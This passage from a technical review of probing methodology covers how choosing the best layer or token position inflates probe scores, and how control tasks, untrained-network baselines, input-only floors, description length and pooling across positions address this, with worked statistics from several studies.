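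Reusing the test set also turns it into a selection set. If a researcher tries ten probe designs, chooses the position for each on held-out data, and reports the design with the highest test score, the researcher has ten chances to be lucky, just as in a search over ten positions. Varma and Simon criticise the article that introduced one of the two classifiers they study for choosing a setting by looking at the cross-validated error and the test error together.

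Probing studies make many choices of this kind. For its final probe, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* first ranked layers and kept the top five. It then compared three types of linear probe and three ways of using the tokens (the last one, an average, or all of them), and finally tried six penalty strengths. Researchers have to make all such choices before looking at the final test data. Even rescaling the hidden states or reducing their number of dimensions should use only the training data.

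Even a perfect random split leaves the same cues in both sets, such as the grey mark in the earlier arrow example. A patch that shows one of these cues can score highest on the selection set and also score well on the test set. Bajwa and Poesio chose layers by cross-validation but based their conclusions mainly on datasets built differently from the training data. Testing on such data can expose a cue that a random split would miss, but a low score may also mean that the two datasets measure slightly different properties.

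### Six brain-wave models and 36 comparisons

Jeon and colleagues measured how much held-out selection changes the results of real probing experiments. They tested five publicly released models trained on electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp, and one model of their own. They cut the recordings into five-second windows and fitted a logistic-regression probe at several stages of each model, from input to output.

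For each model and task, they picked the stage *ŝ* with the highest score on the selection set. If *M*ₛ is the probe's score at stage *s*, the selection penalty is

$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat s}^{\text{test}}$$

The penalty is the amount that the reported score would have gained if the researchers had picked the stage on the test set. They computed it for trained and untrained versions of six models on three benchmarks, which gave 36 cells. Two of the benchmarks used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), and the third used accuracy. The penalty averaged 0.034 and was 0.191 at most. In ten cells it was zero to three decimal places.

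The penalty includes both selection optimism and any loss from a poor choice on the selection set. For the model LaBraM on an Alzheimer's disease recognition task, the last stage scored about 0.92 on the test set and the best stage 0.99, but the stage chosen on the selection set scored only 0.81. The penalty was 0.181, but the score of 0.99 was not necessarily too high by that much.

Jeon and colleagues also checked how the choice affects the common claim that an intermediate layer is more informative than the last one. When a researcher picks the best stage on the test set, the gap between it and the last stage cannot be negative, because the last stage is one of the candidates. In nine of the 36 cells, picking the stage on the test set gave a positive gap, but picking it on the selection set gave a gap below −0.01. In one of them, the trained model LuMamba, the gap changed from +0.006 to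 −0.139.

In 11 cells, five of them in untrained networks, an intermediate stage still beat the last one after held-out selection. The largest gap was 0.202, for the researchers' own model on a task about imagined movements, but the untrained version of that model had a gap of 0.183. The intermediate stage was therefore better mainly because of the network's design rather than its training.

The comparisons with untrained twins and a simple baseline raise further doubts about what these models learn. With the stage chosen on the selection set, an untrained twin matched or beat the trained model for three of six models on sleep stages, three of six on emotions, two of five on imagined movements within the same person, and one of six on detecting a brain response to rare events. The untrained scores also varied with the random weights, differing between two independent sets by 0.030 on average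 and by at most 0.115.

The simple baseline used only the strength of the signal in five frequency bands, without a pretrained model. It beat all six models on emotions. It also beat all five on imagined movements within the same person, with an accuracy of about 0.51 compared with 0.37 for the best model. Five of the six models beat it on sleep stages, but three of those five scored lower than their untrained twins. Choosing the model stage on held-out data would not have revealed any of this, because it corrects the score without showing where the information comes from.

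Jeon and colleagues describe their study as exploratory because they adopted the selection rule after seeing the first results. The study is also only indirect evidence about token positions, because they averaged the hidden states over all tokens before fitting each probe and searched only over stages.

### Two checks with little sign of inflation

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested whether a language model's hidden states, before it writes any code, predict whether that code will work. Di Cicco ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 36 layers, on 444 programming tasks and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. The label was whether the model's first attempt passed the task's tests, and 40% of first attempts did.

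Di Cicco used nested cross-validation with 50 random outer splits, each with 80% of the tasks for training and 20% for testing. Within each training part, an inner cross-validation chose among 40 combinations of the last eight layers and five penalty strengths. Layer 30 was chosen most often, but in only 16 of the 50 splits. Layer 29 was chosen 13 times, layer 33 eight times, and every other layer at least twice.

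This unstable choice of layer had almost no effect on the score. In a separate comparison, the layers' average cross-validated AUC ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878. The nested procedure scored 0.881 on the outer test tasks, so there is no sign that choosing a layer inflated the result. A probe that used only prompt length scored 0.657. When Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from the hidden states, the score was still 0.842.

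The study reports a 95% margin of 0.008 for the nested score, but this margin is for the average over random splits of the same 444 tasks. A standard approximation for a single test on 444 tasks gives a margin of about 0.035, which better indicates how much the score might change with new tasks.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect whether an answer to a question is correct. Their probe first reduces the hidden state at the last token to a few dimensions. To check whether choosing the number of dimensions had inflated their scores, they compared nested cross-validation with ordinary cross-validation on two language models, using 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

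| Model | Nested cross-validation | Ordinary cross-validation with eight dimensions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.905 | 0.910 | +0.005 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.788 | 0.761 | −0.026 |

The comparison only partly supports Cho and colleagues' conclusion that their choice of settings did not inflate the scores. The ordinary score always used eight dimensions and was not selected by a search, so the difference does not measure how much selection inflates scores. The difference is negative for GPT-2-Large, most likely because another number of dimensions suited that model better. In a separate comparison, its score peaked at three dimensions. The paper's main text mentions a search over layers, but the detailed description lists only ten options for the number of dimensions. Cho and colleagues' check therefore provides little evidence about the choice of layer and none about the choice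 of token position.

The outer folds kept all answers to a question together, but the inner folds did not. This could have led to a poor choice of dimensions but could not have inflated the final score, because the outer test questions were new.

### Why the penalty is large in one study and small in another

The inflation depends on the random error in each score, the number of candidates and how strongly the candidates' errors are correlated. The three EEG benchmarks differ most clearly in the amount of test data.

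| Benchmark and task | Selection windows | Test windows | Mean penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA, Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 157 | 159 | 0.075 |
| BCI IV 2a, four imagined movements | 1,152 | 1,152 | 0.016 |
| Lee2019, two imagined movements | 520 | 2,600 | 0.011 |

All penalties above 0.05 came from the Alzheimer's benchmark. Its small number of windows can't fully explain them. If the 159 test windows were independent, the measured AUC of a probe with a true AUC of 0.9 would have a standard deviation of about 0.025. Even with 12 equally good stages and completely independent errors, the best score would be too high by only about 0.04.

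Differences between people are the more likely reason for the rest. The 159 windows come from four people, and windows from the same person resemble each other, so the effective sample size is far below 159. The selection set also contained different people, and a stage that worked well for them sometimes worked badly for the four in the test set. The benchmark with four imagined movements had only two people in its test set, yet its mean penalty was small. The trained models' best stages on that benchmark scored only 0.31 to 0.34, with chance at 0.25, so picking the wrong stage could not lower the score much.

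Number of candidates explains less. Di Cicco's search had 40 candidates, more than the 12 stages of the largest search that Jeon and colleagues describe in detail, and showed no visible inflation. But the eight layers were neighbours near the end of the network, and every probe faced the same tasks. Hidden states in adjacent layers are usually similar, so the probes probably failed on many of the same tasks. What matters is how much the *differences* between candidates vary by chance. If two scores each have a standard deviation σ and a correlation *r*, their difference has a standard deviation of

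$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

If σ is 0.018, which is roughly right for 444 tasks, this is 0.025 when the errors are independent and 0.006 when their correlation is 0.95.

Near-ties on the selection set therefore do little harm when the candidates make nearly the same errors, but are more harmful when the candidates differ on the test data. Jeon and colleagues ran the same comparison between a trained model and its untrained counterpart twice, and because the selection scores were nearly tied, a different stage was selected in each run. The trained model's advantage was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other.

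Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, argued from near-ties that selecting the best layer had little effect. The study probed language models for signs of prediction errors that the model's own confidence does not reveal. In each model, the top three layers' scores differed by less than 0.015, while typical scores were between 0.1 and 0.3. Switching to the second- or third-best layer would therefore change the score little, but those layers also made the top three partly by luck, so the near-ties do not rule out inflation.

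Carmichael's comparison with separate test data is more direct. The chosen layer scored lower on the test data than on the selection data in nine of 12 models, and the average absolute difference was 4.3% of the score. The largest drop was from 0.275 to 0.236. If higher and lower scores were equally likely, nine or more of 12 would be lower about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of inflation.

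### The missing measurement for token positions

No published study appears to have directly measured selection optimism over token positions. The evidence above concerns layers, stages and probe settings, as does the range of 0.001 to 0.019 that Acharya and colleagues report in their study of spelling. *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training* (2025) comes close. It probes an image encoder one token at a time and also removes tokens one by one, each time choosing the token whose removal reduces validation accuracy least. It uses the results to rank the tokens by importance, but does not compare the selected tokens' scores with their scores on fresh data.

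The optimism could well be larger for positions than for layers. If patch and stage scores have equally large and equally correlated random errors, the best of 576 patches exceeds the average by 1.9 times as much as the best of 12 stages does. But errors may be more or less correlated across patches than across stages, and a stronger correlation across patches could outweigh the effect of the larger search.

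If the hidden states were saved, researchers could measure the inflation from choosing the best position without running the network again. For each layer, they would choose the most accurate position on half of the test groups and record its accuracy on both halves. The average difference between the two accuracies over many random splits estimates how much a search on half the data inflates accuracy. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels would estimate the inflation when no position carries information.

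## Control tasks, untrained networks and input-only baselines

A probe can score well on new inputs, at a position chosen on separate data, even if the network has not computed the property. The probe may have memorised the label of each word or diagram it saw in training, or it may rely on a cue already plain in the input. Both strategies work equally well on the selection and test sets, so held-out selection leaves the score unchanged.

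Acharya and colleagues ran into memorisation while developing their study of spelling. They trained a probe on Qwen3-8B to predict a word's most frequent letter, using about 100 words. When they split the examples at random, the same words appeared in the training and test data, and the probe scored 100%. When they kept all examples of a word on one side of the split, accuracy was 36%, compared with 31% for always giving the most common answer. The 36% was too low because each probe had only about 26 words to learn from. With examples from 6,000 words and the same kind of split, accuracy was 85%, compared with 26% for the most common answer.

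### Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers can't always hold out words, because words like "the" and "run" appear throughout ordinary text. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) instead proposed measuring how well the probe can memorise. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it.

In part-of-speech tagging, the real label of "run" is "verb" in "I run" and "noun" in "a long run". For the control task, the researcher assigns each word one random tag. If "run" gets "adjective", it keeps that label in every training and test sentence. No network could have learned this rule from text, so a probe can get "run" right only if the hidden state identifies the word and the probe has memorised its tag. The highest possible score is therefore the share of test words that also occur in the training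 data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Hewitt and Liang drew the tags in their real proportions, so that a common tag was equally common in both tasks.

Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \operatorname{acc}_{\text{real}} - \operatorname{acc}_{\text{control}}$$

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. Besides tagging, they tested whether probes could find the word that each word grammatically depends on. For the control version of this dependency task, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

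| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Tagging, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Tagging, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Dependencies, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependencies, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The three tagging probes are almost equally accurate, but the large one can learn nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its score is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Using fewer hidden units, penalising large weights and training on fewer sentences could each raise selectivity, but dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe at the time, did not reliably do so.

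Control accuracy measures how well the probe can do by memorising, not how much of its real score came from memorising. The large tagging probe's selectivity of 4.5 points therefore does not mean that only 4.5 points of its accuracy are genuine. The probe may have used a genuine part-of-speech signal throughout, but we cannot determine this from selectivity alone.

### Selectivity after a search over positions

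A search raises the accuracy on both tasks, and a researcher can deal with this in two ways. One is to run the same search twice and subtract the results:

$$\max_t \operatorname{acc}^{\text{real}}_{l,t} - \max_t \operatorname{acc}^{\text{control}}_{l,t}$$

If no position carries information and the probes have the same chance to memorise in both tasks, the two maxima are too high by about the same amount, and the difference averages zero. The other way is to choose a position *t̂* by its real accuracy on the selection set, and to measure both accuracies there on the test set:

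$$\operatorname{acc}^{\text{real}}_{l,\hat t}(D_{\text{test}}) - \operatorname{acc}^{\text{control}}_{l,\hat t}(D_{\text{test}})$$

This needs a control probe at only one position, and neither accuracy has an advantage from the search.

A third method, computing selectivity at every position and reporting the highest value, brings the bias back and makes it larger. It favors positions where chance raised the real probe's accuracy and lowered the control probe's. Selectivity is a difference between two noisy accuracies, so with 200 yes-or-no examples its standard deviation is 5 points, compared with 3.5 for accuracy alone. The best of 100 independent positions without information would have a selectivity of about 13 points.

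The next table compares the three methods for a layer with 100 independent positions, of which at most one is informative. Every set has 200 yes-or-no examples, and the control probes perform at chance at every position.

| True selectivity of the informative position | Same search on both tasks | Position chosen on held-out data | Highest selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 0 | 13 |
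| 10 points | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 20 points | 11 | 20 | 20 |

Running the same search on the real and control tasks understates a real signal. Once one position is clearly best, luck adds little to the maximum on the real task, but it still adds the full nine points to the maximum on the control task. The method is therefore good for testing whether a layer holds any signal, but held-out selection is better for estimating how much. A researcher can also choose the most selective position on the selection set, as long as the reported value comes from the test set.

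Control scores vary with the random assignment of labels, so it is worth drawing several assignments. If every type has only one real label, as when all versions of a diagram share a label, repeating the control search is almost the same as running a permutation test that shuffles labels by group. The maxima from the shuffled labels can then serve as the control scores without extra computation.

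### A control task for image patches

It is less obvious which inputs should share a random label when they are image patches, because patches are not drawn from a vocabulary. Several vision studies assign a random label to each image separately. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) shuffles the labels of its images and treats the resulting low accuracy as support for its probes. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) shuffles the training labels of a 1,000-category task and reports test accuracies between 0.02% and 0.20% across all layers, where chance is 0.1%.

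Such results are close to guaranteed, because if every image has its own random label, nothing a probe memorises about the training images can help on the test images, however large the probe is. Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words recur in the training and test sets. A control with one label per image can reveal a serious error, such as the same saved vector appearing in both sets, but it does not measure memorisation.

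The same problem limits a check in *To See or To Please* (2026), whose probes distinguished real images from noise images with at least 99% accuracy. To answer the objection that a probe can separate any two groups of hidden states, the study also trained probes on real images with random yes-or-no labels. These probes scored no higher than 53% at any layer of three vision-language models. The study was right to run this control at every layer, as it had with the real task. But random labels put the same mixture of images into both groups, so the result does not show how easily a probe would separate groups that differ in some trivial way.

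A control task for images needs types that recur. One can be built as follows.

1. List the features that a probe might recognise and memorise, such as the colours of the nodes in a diagram, leaving out any that determine the real label.
2. Treat each combination of these features as a type, and make sure that every type occurs in both the training and the test images.
3. Draw a random label for each type, in the same proportions as the real labels.
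4. Train the same probes at the same positions, and repeat with new random labels.

Suppose the real label is the direction of an arrow between two nodes, and each node has one of eight colours. The control task randomly assigns "forward" or "backward" to each of the 64 colour combinations. A probe can beat chance only by decoding the colours and memorising the label assigned to each combination. With only three or four combinations, the random labels would often resemble the real ones by accident. With as many combinations as images, no combination would recur, so memorised labels wouldn't help the probe on new images.

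A shared probe can also use position to predict labels if each patch or token has its own label. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, dealt with this problem in language models. They took hidden states from a model's written reasoning and inserted each one into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled each state by whether that run gave the right answer. States from early tokens led to right answers more often than states from late ones, so a probe might have predicted the labels simply by estimating how far along the reasoning a state came from.

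Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls. The first gives all states at one position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. The second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so that every position keeps its success rate but nothing else predicts the label. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, averaged over 25 tasks, the real probe had an area under the ROC curve of 0.84, compared with 0.62 and 0.55 for the two controls. The hidden states encode position, but position explains only a small part of the result. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the controls showed a failure on a causal judgement task, where the real probe scored 0.52 and its selectivity against the two controls was −0.02 and 0.04.

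*Refit the Probe* uses a related control for tasks with a label at every token, moving whole label sequences from one input to another. Over ten shuffles, control accuracy stayed at the level expected from the label frequencies at each position (about 24% on a task with nested brackets), while the real probes scored 100%.

Neither of Mehrafarin and Konstas's controls helps if each position has its own probe, as is usual for images of a fixed size. The first control would give each probe the same label for every image, and the second would be an ordinary shuffle.

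### Objections from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction behind control tasks, between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that has learned it. They argue that probing should estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the hidden state *R* reduces uncertainty about the label *T*:

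$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R)$$

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label before the hidden state is known, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. No probe's average loss on new data can be lower than *H*(*T* | *R*), so a probe with a lower loss gives a closer estimate of it. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, because choosing a weaker one for its selectivity makes the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues also point out that a lookup table is the ideal solution to a control task, and they see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning words is part of knowing a language. Their argument about memorisation is weaker when the question is what a network represents, because the memorising happens in the probe.

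Pimentel and colleagues accept that, on the information-theoretic view, a network's hidden states can't contain more information about the label than the input does, because the network computes them from the input. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, the states contain just as much information as the input. The same reasoning applies to a single vector in a model like BERT, where every token can draw on the whole sentence. In principle, each position then holds all the information in the sentence, and searching for the best position is pointless. Positions still differ in how easily a probe can extract the property. Pimentel and colleagues call for a rigorous definition of this ease but don't offer one.

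They do propose an alternative to control tasks, which changes the hidden states and keeps the real labels. A control function **c** throws away part of the hidden state, for instance everything except the identity of the word. The gain is the information lost:

$$\mathcal{G} = H(T\mid \mathbf{c}(R)) - H(T\mid R)$$

They estimated this gain for a multilingual version of BERT over fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. For parts of speech, the gain was positive in only five languages and always below 9% of the total uncertainty. For grammatical dependencies, it was positive in all eleven and reached 12% in English. In theory the gain can't be negative, but the estimate for Turkish parts of speech was −4%, because the probes had too little data to extract everything that BERT's vectors contain. So even in this framework, the results depend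 on how easily a probe can extract the information.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction using the same mathematics. They write the probe's average loss as

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The last term measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities *q* are from the true ones *p*. A low loss can therefore come from hidden states that are rich in information or from a probe that fits closely, the two explanations Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate. Zhu and Rudzicz also showed that selectivity and gain are equivalent if both are differences in loss and the randomisation is perfect. Their errors then differ only by terms unrelated to the hidden states.

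Perfect randomisation here means that the control labels are independent of the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang's labels are not, because they depend on the word, which can be recovered from the hidden state. If they were independent, no probe could have scored 93% on them. The experiments also give the equivalence little support. Over more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was between 0.09 and 0.16. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because two ways of measuring the same criterion, by accuracy and by loss, correlated no better (0.06 to 0.18). All of these correlations are weak, so choosing probes by selectivity could easily lead to different probes than choosing them by gain.

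### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned ease of extraction into a number. Suppose Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In the version called online coding, she sends a small first block without any compression, at log₂ *K* bits per label. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predicted probabilities to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

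$$L = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{J}\ \sum_{i\in B_j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i\mid h_i)}$$

Here *B*₁ to *B*_J are the blocks, *n*₁ is the number of labels in the first one, and *q*ⱼ₋₁ is the probability the probe gives the correct label after training on all blocks before block *j*. If the probe can learn the rule from a few examples, most labels take almost no bits to encode, but if it has to memorise a label for every word, it keeps making mistakes that each add many bits until late in the process.

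On Hewitt and Liang's tagging data, description length distinguished the real task from the control task even where accuracy did not. At ELMo's embedding layer, where vectors don't yet depend on context, a large probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on the real one (93.7%). But encoding the control labels took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real tags. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs at this layer. Accuracy was no higher on the real task in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real task in all ten.

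Choosing the position with the shortest code is still a search, but its effect is easy to bound. Suppose there are two equally likely labels, so each takes one bit to send uncompressed. If the labels are independent of each other and of the hidden states, a code saves *k* bits or more with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, because the probabilities it assigns to all possible label sequences add up to one. For 100 positions, the probability that any of them saves 11 bits or more is therefore at most 100/2¹¹, or just under 5%, however the positions are correlated. Keeping it below 5% for 576 patches takes a cutoff of 14 bits. The bound holds only if the researcher does not tune the probe on the labels being sent. A cue such as the grey mark in the earlier arrow example would still pass, because it allows a simple rule and therefore a short code.

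### Control accuracy depends on the hidden states too

Control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) compared GPT-2 with a copy that had random weights. A small neural-network probe scored 70% on the control task with the trained model and 46% with the random one. A linear probe scored 49% and 36%, respectively. Training evidently made it easier for a probe to identify the word a vector stands for, and therefore to memorise that word's label.

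Control tasks and the random model gave more sharply conflicting results for Li and colleagues' own method, which adds a learned prefix to the input and has the language model itself produce the label, instead of training a separate probe. Its selectivity was the lowest of the three methods, at 20 points compared with 24 and 41 for the two probes. On real tags with the random model, however, it scored only 13%, about the same as always giving the most common tag, while the two probes scored 48% and 39%. The low selectivity suggests that the method memorises a great deal, but Li and colleagues trust the random-model result, which suggests that it learns almost nothing by itself.

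Differences in selectivity between layers or positions are therefore ambiguous. Linear probes tagged words slightly better from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may only look better because word identity is easier to read there. That is plausible, but a position could also have high selectivity only because its representation no longer identifies the word. Researchers who compare positions should report task and control accuracy, not only the difference.

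### Untrained networks

A control task changes the labels, but we can instead keep the labels and repeat the whole analysis on the same network with random weights. If the untrained network scores as well as the trained one, training did not make the property decodable.

The random BERT demonstration in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why this comparison is needed. Besides the uncorrected correlations described earlier, the paper reports results from a simple probe trained on each layer of the random network to predict whether 300 film-review sentences were positive or negative. Its accuracy on held-out sentences was clearly above chance. Correcting for the number of tests would not remove this result, because a network with random weights still turns different words into different vectors, and an average of those vectors contains some information about which words occurred.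 A probe can use this to learn that "awful" tends to mean a bad review, even though the network itself is untrained.

The paper's formal test used 1,000 sentences, the trained BERT and 100 randomly initialized copies. The p-value is computed as in a permutation test, with the random networks' scores in place of the shuffled scores. Every layer of the trained model scored well above chance, but none was significantly better than the random networks, though the later layers came closest.

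Two further experiments gave more mixed results. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to test whether probes could predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. The random baseline for this experiment kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did better, and the difference was clearly significant by the last layers.

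Randomising everything tests whether training made the property easier to decode. Randomising everything except the word vectors tests whether the trained layers add anything to them. The paper also lists random rotations of the hidden states, but that null is no use for an ordinary linear probe, which can rotate its weights to match and get the same score.

A layer can contain the information even if a probe on it does no better than a probe on the untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about parts of speech, which a probe can largely read from the word vectors. Accuracy can also understate the difference between trained and random layers. Voita and Titov put random layers on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, and a probe tagged words with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained first layer. Encoding the labels took about 294,000 bits with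 the random layers and 192,000 with the trained layer.

A researcher who searches over positions should repeat the search in every random network, though this does not cancel the inflation exactly. If hidden states at different positions are more alike in an untrained network than in a trained one, luck will raise the untrained network's best score less, and the trained network will look better than it should. Choosing the position on held-out data in both networks avoids this bias. The comparison also needs more than one random network, since the untrained EEG models that Jeon and colleagues tested gave noticeably different scores with different random weights.

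### Input-only baselines

Probing an untrained network shows what information survives random processing. An input-only baseline tests how well a few simple features of the input predict the label without the network. Reblitz-Richardson's word-count floor, described earlier, is one example, and Acharya and colleagues built their whole study of spelling around such baselines.

They tested 16 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on eleven tasks, such as naming a word's last letter or counting how often a letter occurs in it. For each task, they trained several predictors that saw only the word: its length, the set of letters in it without their order, the letter the question asked about (if any), and combinations of these. They used the best predictor's accuracy as the floor. They fitted the predictors on the same splits as the probes, with no word in both the training and test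 data.

The floor overturned one result completely. Acharya and colleagues wanted to know how much of a probe's score at the end of the prompt remains if the prompt does not ask about the property. With a baseline *b*, the share that remains is

$$\text{retained} = \frac{a_{\text{no question}} - b}{a_{\text{question}} - b}$$

With three worked examples in the prompt, average probe accuracy for a word's last letter was about 94.5% when the prompt asked for the letter and 54.8% when it only mentioned the word. The word-only floor, based on the set of letters in the word, was 55.2%, because some letters end English words far more often than others and the set narrows the choice. Measured from this floor, the share of the signal that remained without the question was −0.009, so the models' hidden states gave the probe nothing beyond what a list of the word's letters would have. Measured instead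 from the 14.5% accuracy of always guessing the most common letter, the retained share was 0.503, which would suggest that the models carry a word's last letter forward whether or not they need it. The floor result holds only for prompts with worked examples; without them, 32% of the signal remained above the floor.

Floors can also reveal faults in a dataset. On the original letter-counting task, only two of the 16 models beat the floor. Acharya and colleagues had chosen examples so that high counts were well represented. Word length therefore predicted the answer, because a letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word. After they balanced the lengths, the queried letter and the number of repeated letters still predicted the count. They rebuilt the task so that none of these three cues helped, and the floor fell from 68% to 40%. Fourteen models beat the new floor.

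Choosing the predictors for an input-only baseline takes judgement. A strong enough predictor can work out anything a network can work out from its input, so no probe result would beat an unrestricted baseline. Acharya and colleagues excluded predictors that determine the answer, such as word length when the task was to name the length. The baseline should include the shortcuts that would make a result uninteresting, but researchers may disagree about which those are, and they can't include a shortcut that nobody thought of.

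For images, a natural baseline is a classifier trained on the raw pixels of the patch being probed. In the arrow example, this classifier would detect the grey mark and score 70%, the same as the probe. But attention can copy information about the mark into other patches, so the baseline should also include simple features of the whole image.

Comparing a best-position score with a floor also unfairly favors the probe, because the probe's score may be the best from hundreds of positions, while the floor is the best from a handful of predictors. Acharya and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the layer for each part of the data using the other parts.

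Holding out words also prevents a probe from memorising the labels of test words, because it never sees those words in training. Acharya and colleagues did not run a control task, but a probe trained on a random label for each word would have scored at chance on the held-out words by design. But their split allowed training and test words to share tokens, so a probe could still have memorised that words ending in a certain token end in a certain letter.

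### What each baseline rules out

The baselines address different errors, so passing one is little evidence of passing another. The table covers cases where the researcher either repeats the position search for the baseline or chooses the position on separate data.

| Baseline | What a clearly higher probe score rules out | What could still explain the score |
|---|---|---|
| Random label for each example | Lucky guessing | Memorised types, surface cues |
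| Control task with one random label per type | Memorised types as a sufficient explanation | Surface cues that several types share |
| Types held out of the training data | Memorised types | Surface cues, smaller parts that types share |
| Network with all weights random | Information that the architecture passes on without training | Surface cues that training made easier to read |
| Trained word vectors with random layers above | Information already available in the word vectors | Surface cues that the trained layers combine or amplify |
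| Input-only floor | The shortcuts included in the floor | Shortcuts left out of the floor |

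## Scores that combine positions instead of picking one

A researcher who searches for the best position has to repeat the search for every baseline or choose the position on separate data. Neither step is necessary if the researcher avoids the search, either by naming one position in advance or by building a probe that combines many positions into one prediction per input.

### A position fixed in advance

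For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe at a fixed position *t*₀ gives each input the score $w\cdot h_{t_0}+b$ and predicts "yes" if the score is above zero. With no signal, its accuracy averages 50%, and the ordinary significance cutoff for a single test applies. The method assumes that the network has the information at that position. If it doesn't, the probe scores near chance, even when a probe at an adjacent position would have scored 90%.

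Sometimes the research question determines the position. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines whether a model has settled on an answer before it writes any reasoning. The probe uses the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning starts. Its direction is the average hidden state for training questions that the model answers "yes", minus the average for those it answers "no".

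"The last token" can mean different things, so a study should name the exact token. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), the term refers to a token that the chat format adds after the statement, such as a line break, not the end of the statement itself.

### The average over positions

A probe can also read the average of all *T* hidden states. For a linear probe, this is the same as scoring every position and averaging the scores:

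$$w\cdot\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t\right)+b=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(w\cdot h_t+b\right)$$

Bajwa and Poesio average the scores, which also lets them display a score for each token. Averaging works well if many positions carry the same signal in the same form, and badly if only a few do.

In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) compared 19 ways to turn a passage's hidden states into one vector, for 17 properties such as academic tone, in three language models. The best rule, which uses windows of tokens, had an average AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. It led by 0.042 to 0.113 on six properties of medium difficulty, which accounts for nearly all of the average difference. Agarwal chose each model's layer by how well plain averaging performed on training data, to avoid favouring the eventual winner. This could still favour rules that resemble averaging, but the ranking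 hardly changed at other layers.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that combining tokens recovers a signal that no single position retains. A higher score for the average is not enough to show this, because, as *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) points out, the gain could come from one informative region or from combining several.

An average can contain information that the network never computed. Suppose each patch's hidden state encodes only whether that patch shows a red dot. The average then encodes how many patches show a dot, although no single position does. This count comes from the averaging, so an input-only baseline should average over the same patches.

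### The highest token score

The probe can instead score every token and keep the highest score, $\max_t\,(w\cdot h_t)+b$. This maximum uses no labels, so it does not inflate accuracy.

Taking the maximum score over each input's positions suits signals that appear in only a few tokens. Suppose each input has 576 positions, with independent scores that have a standard deviation of 1. If one position in every positive input scores 5 points higher on average, the maximum separates positive from negative inputs with an AUC of about 0.97, while the average score reaches only 0.56. If every position in the positive inputs scores 0.2 points higher instead, the average separates them almost perfectly and the maximum reaches only about 0.65.

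Taking the maximum over tokens causes more false alarms on longer texts. If each harmless token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a text of 100 harmless tokens triggers a false alarm about 10% of the time, and a text of 1,000 about 63% of the time. Differences in length can also raise the AUC. If positive texts are twice as long as negative ones and the token scores are pure noise, the longer text has the higher maximum two thirds of the time, which gives an AUC of 0.67 even though the hidden states contain no information about the label.

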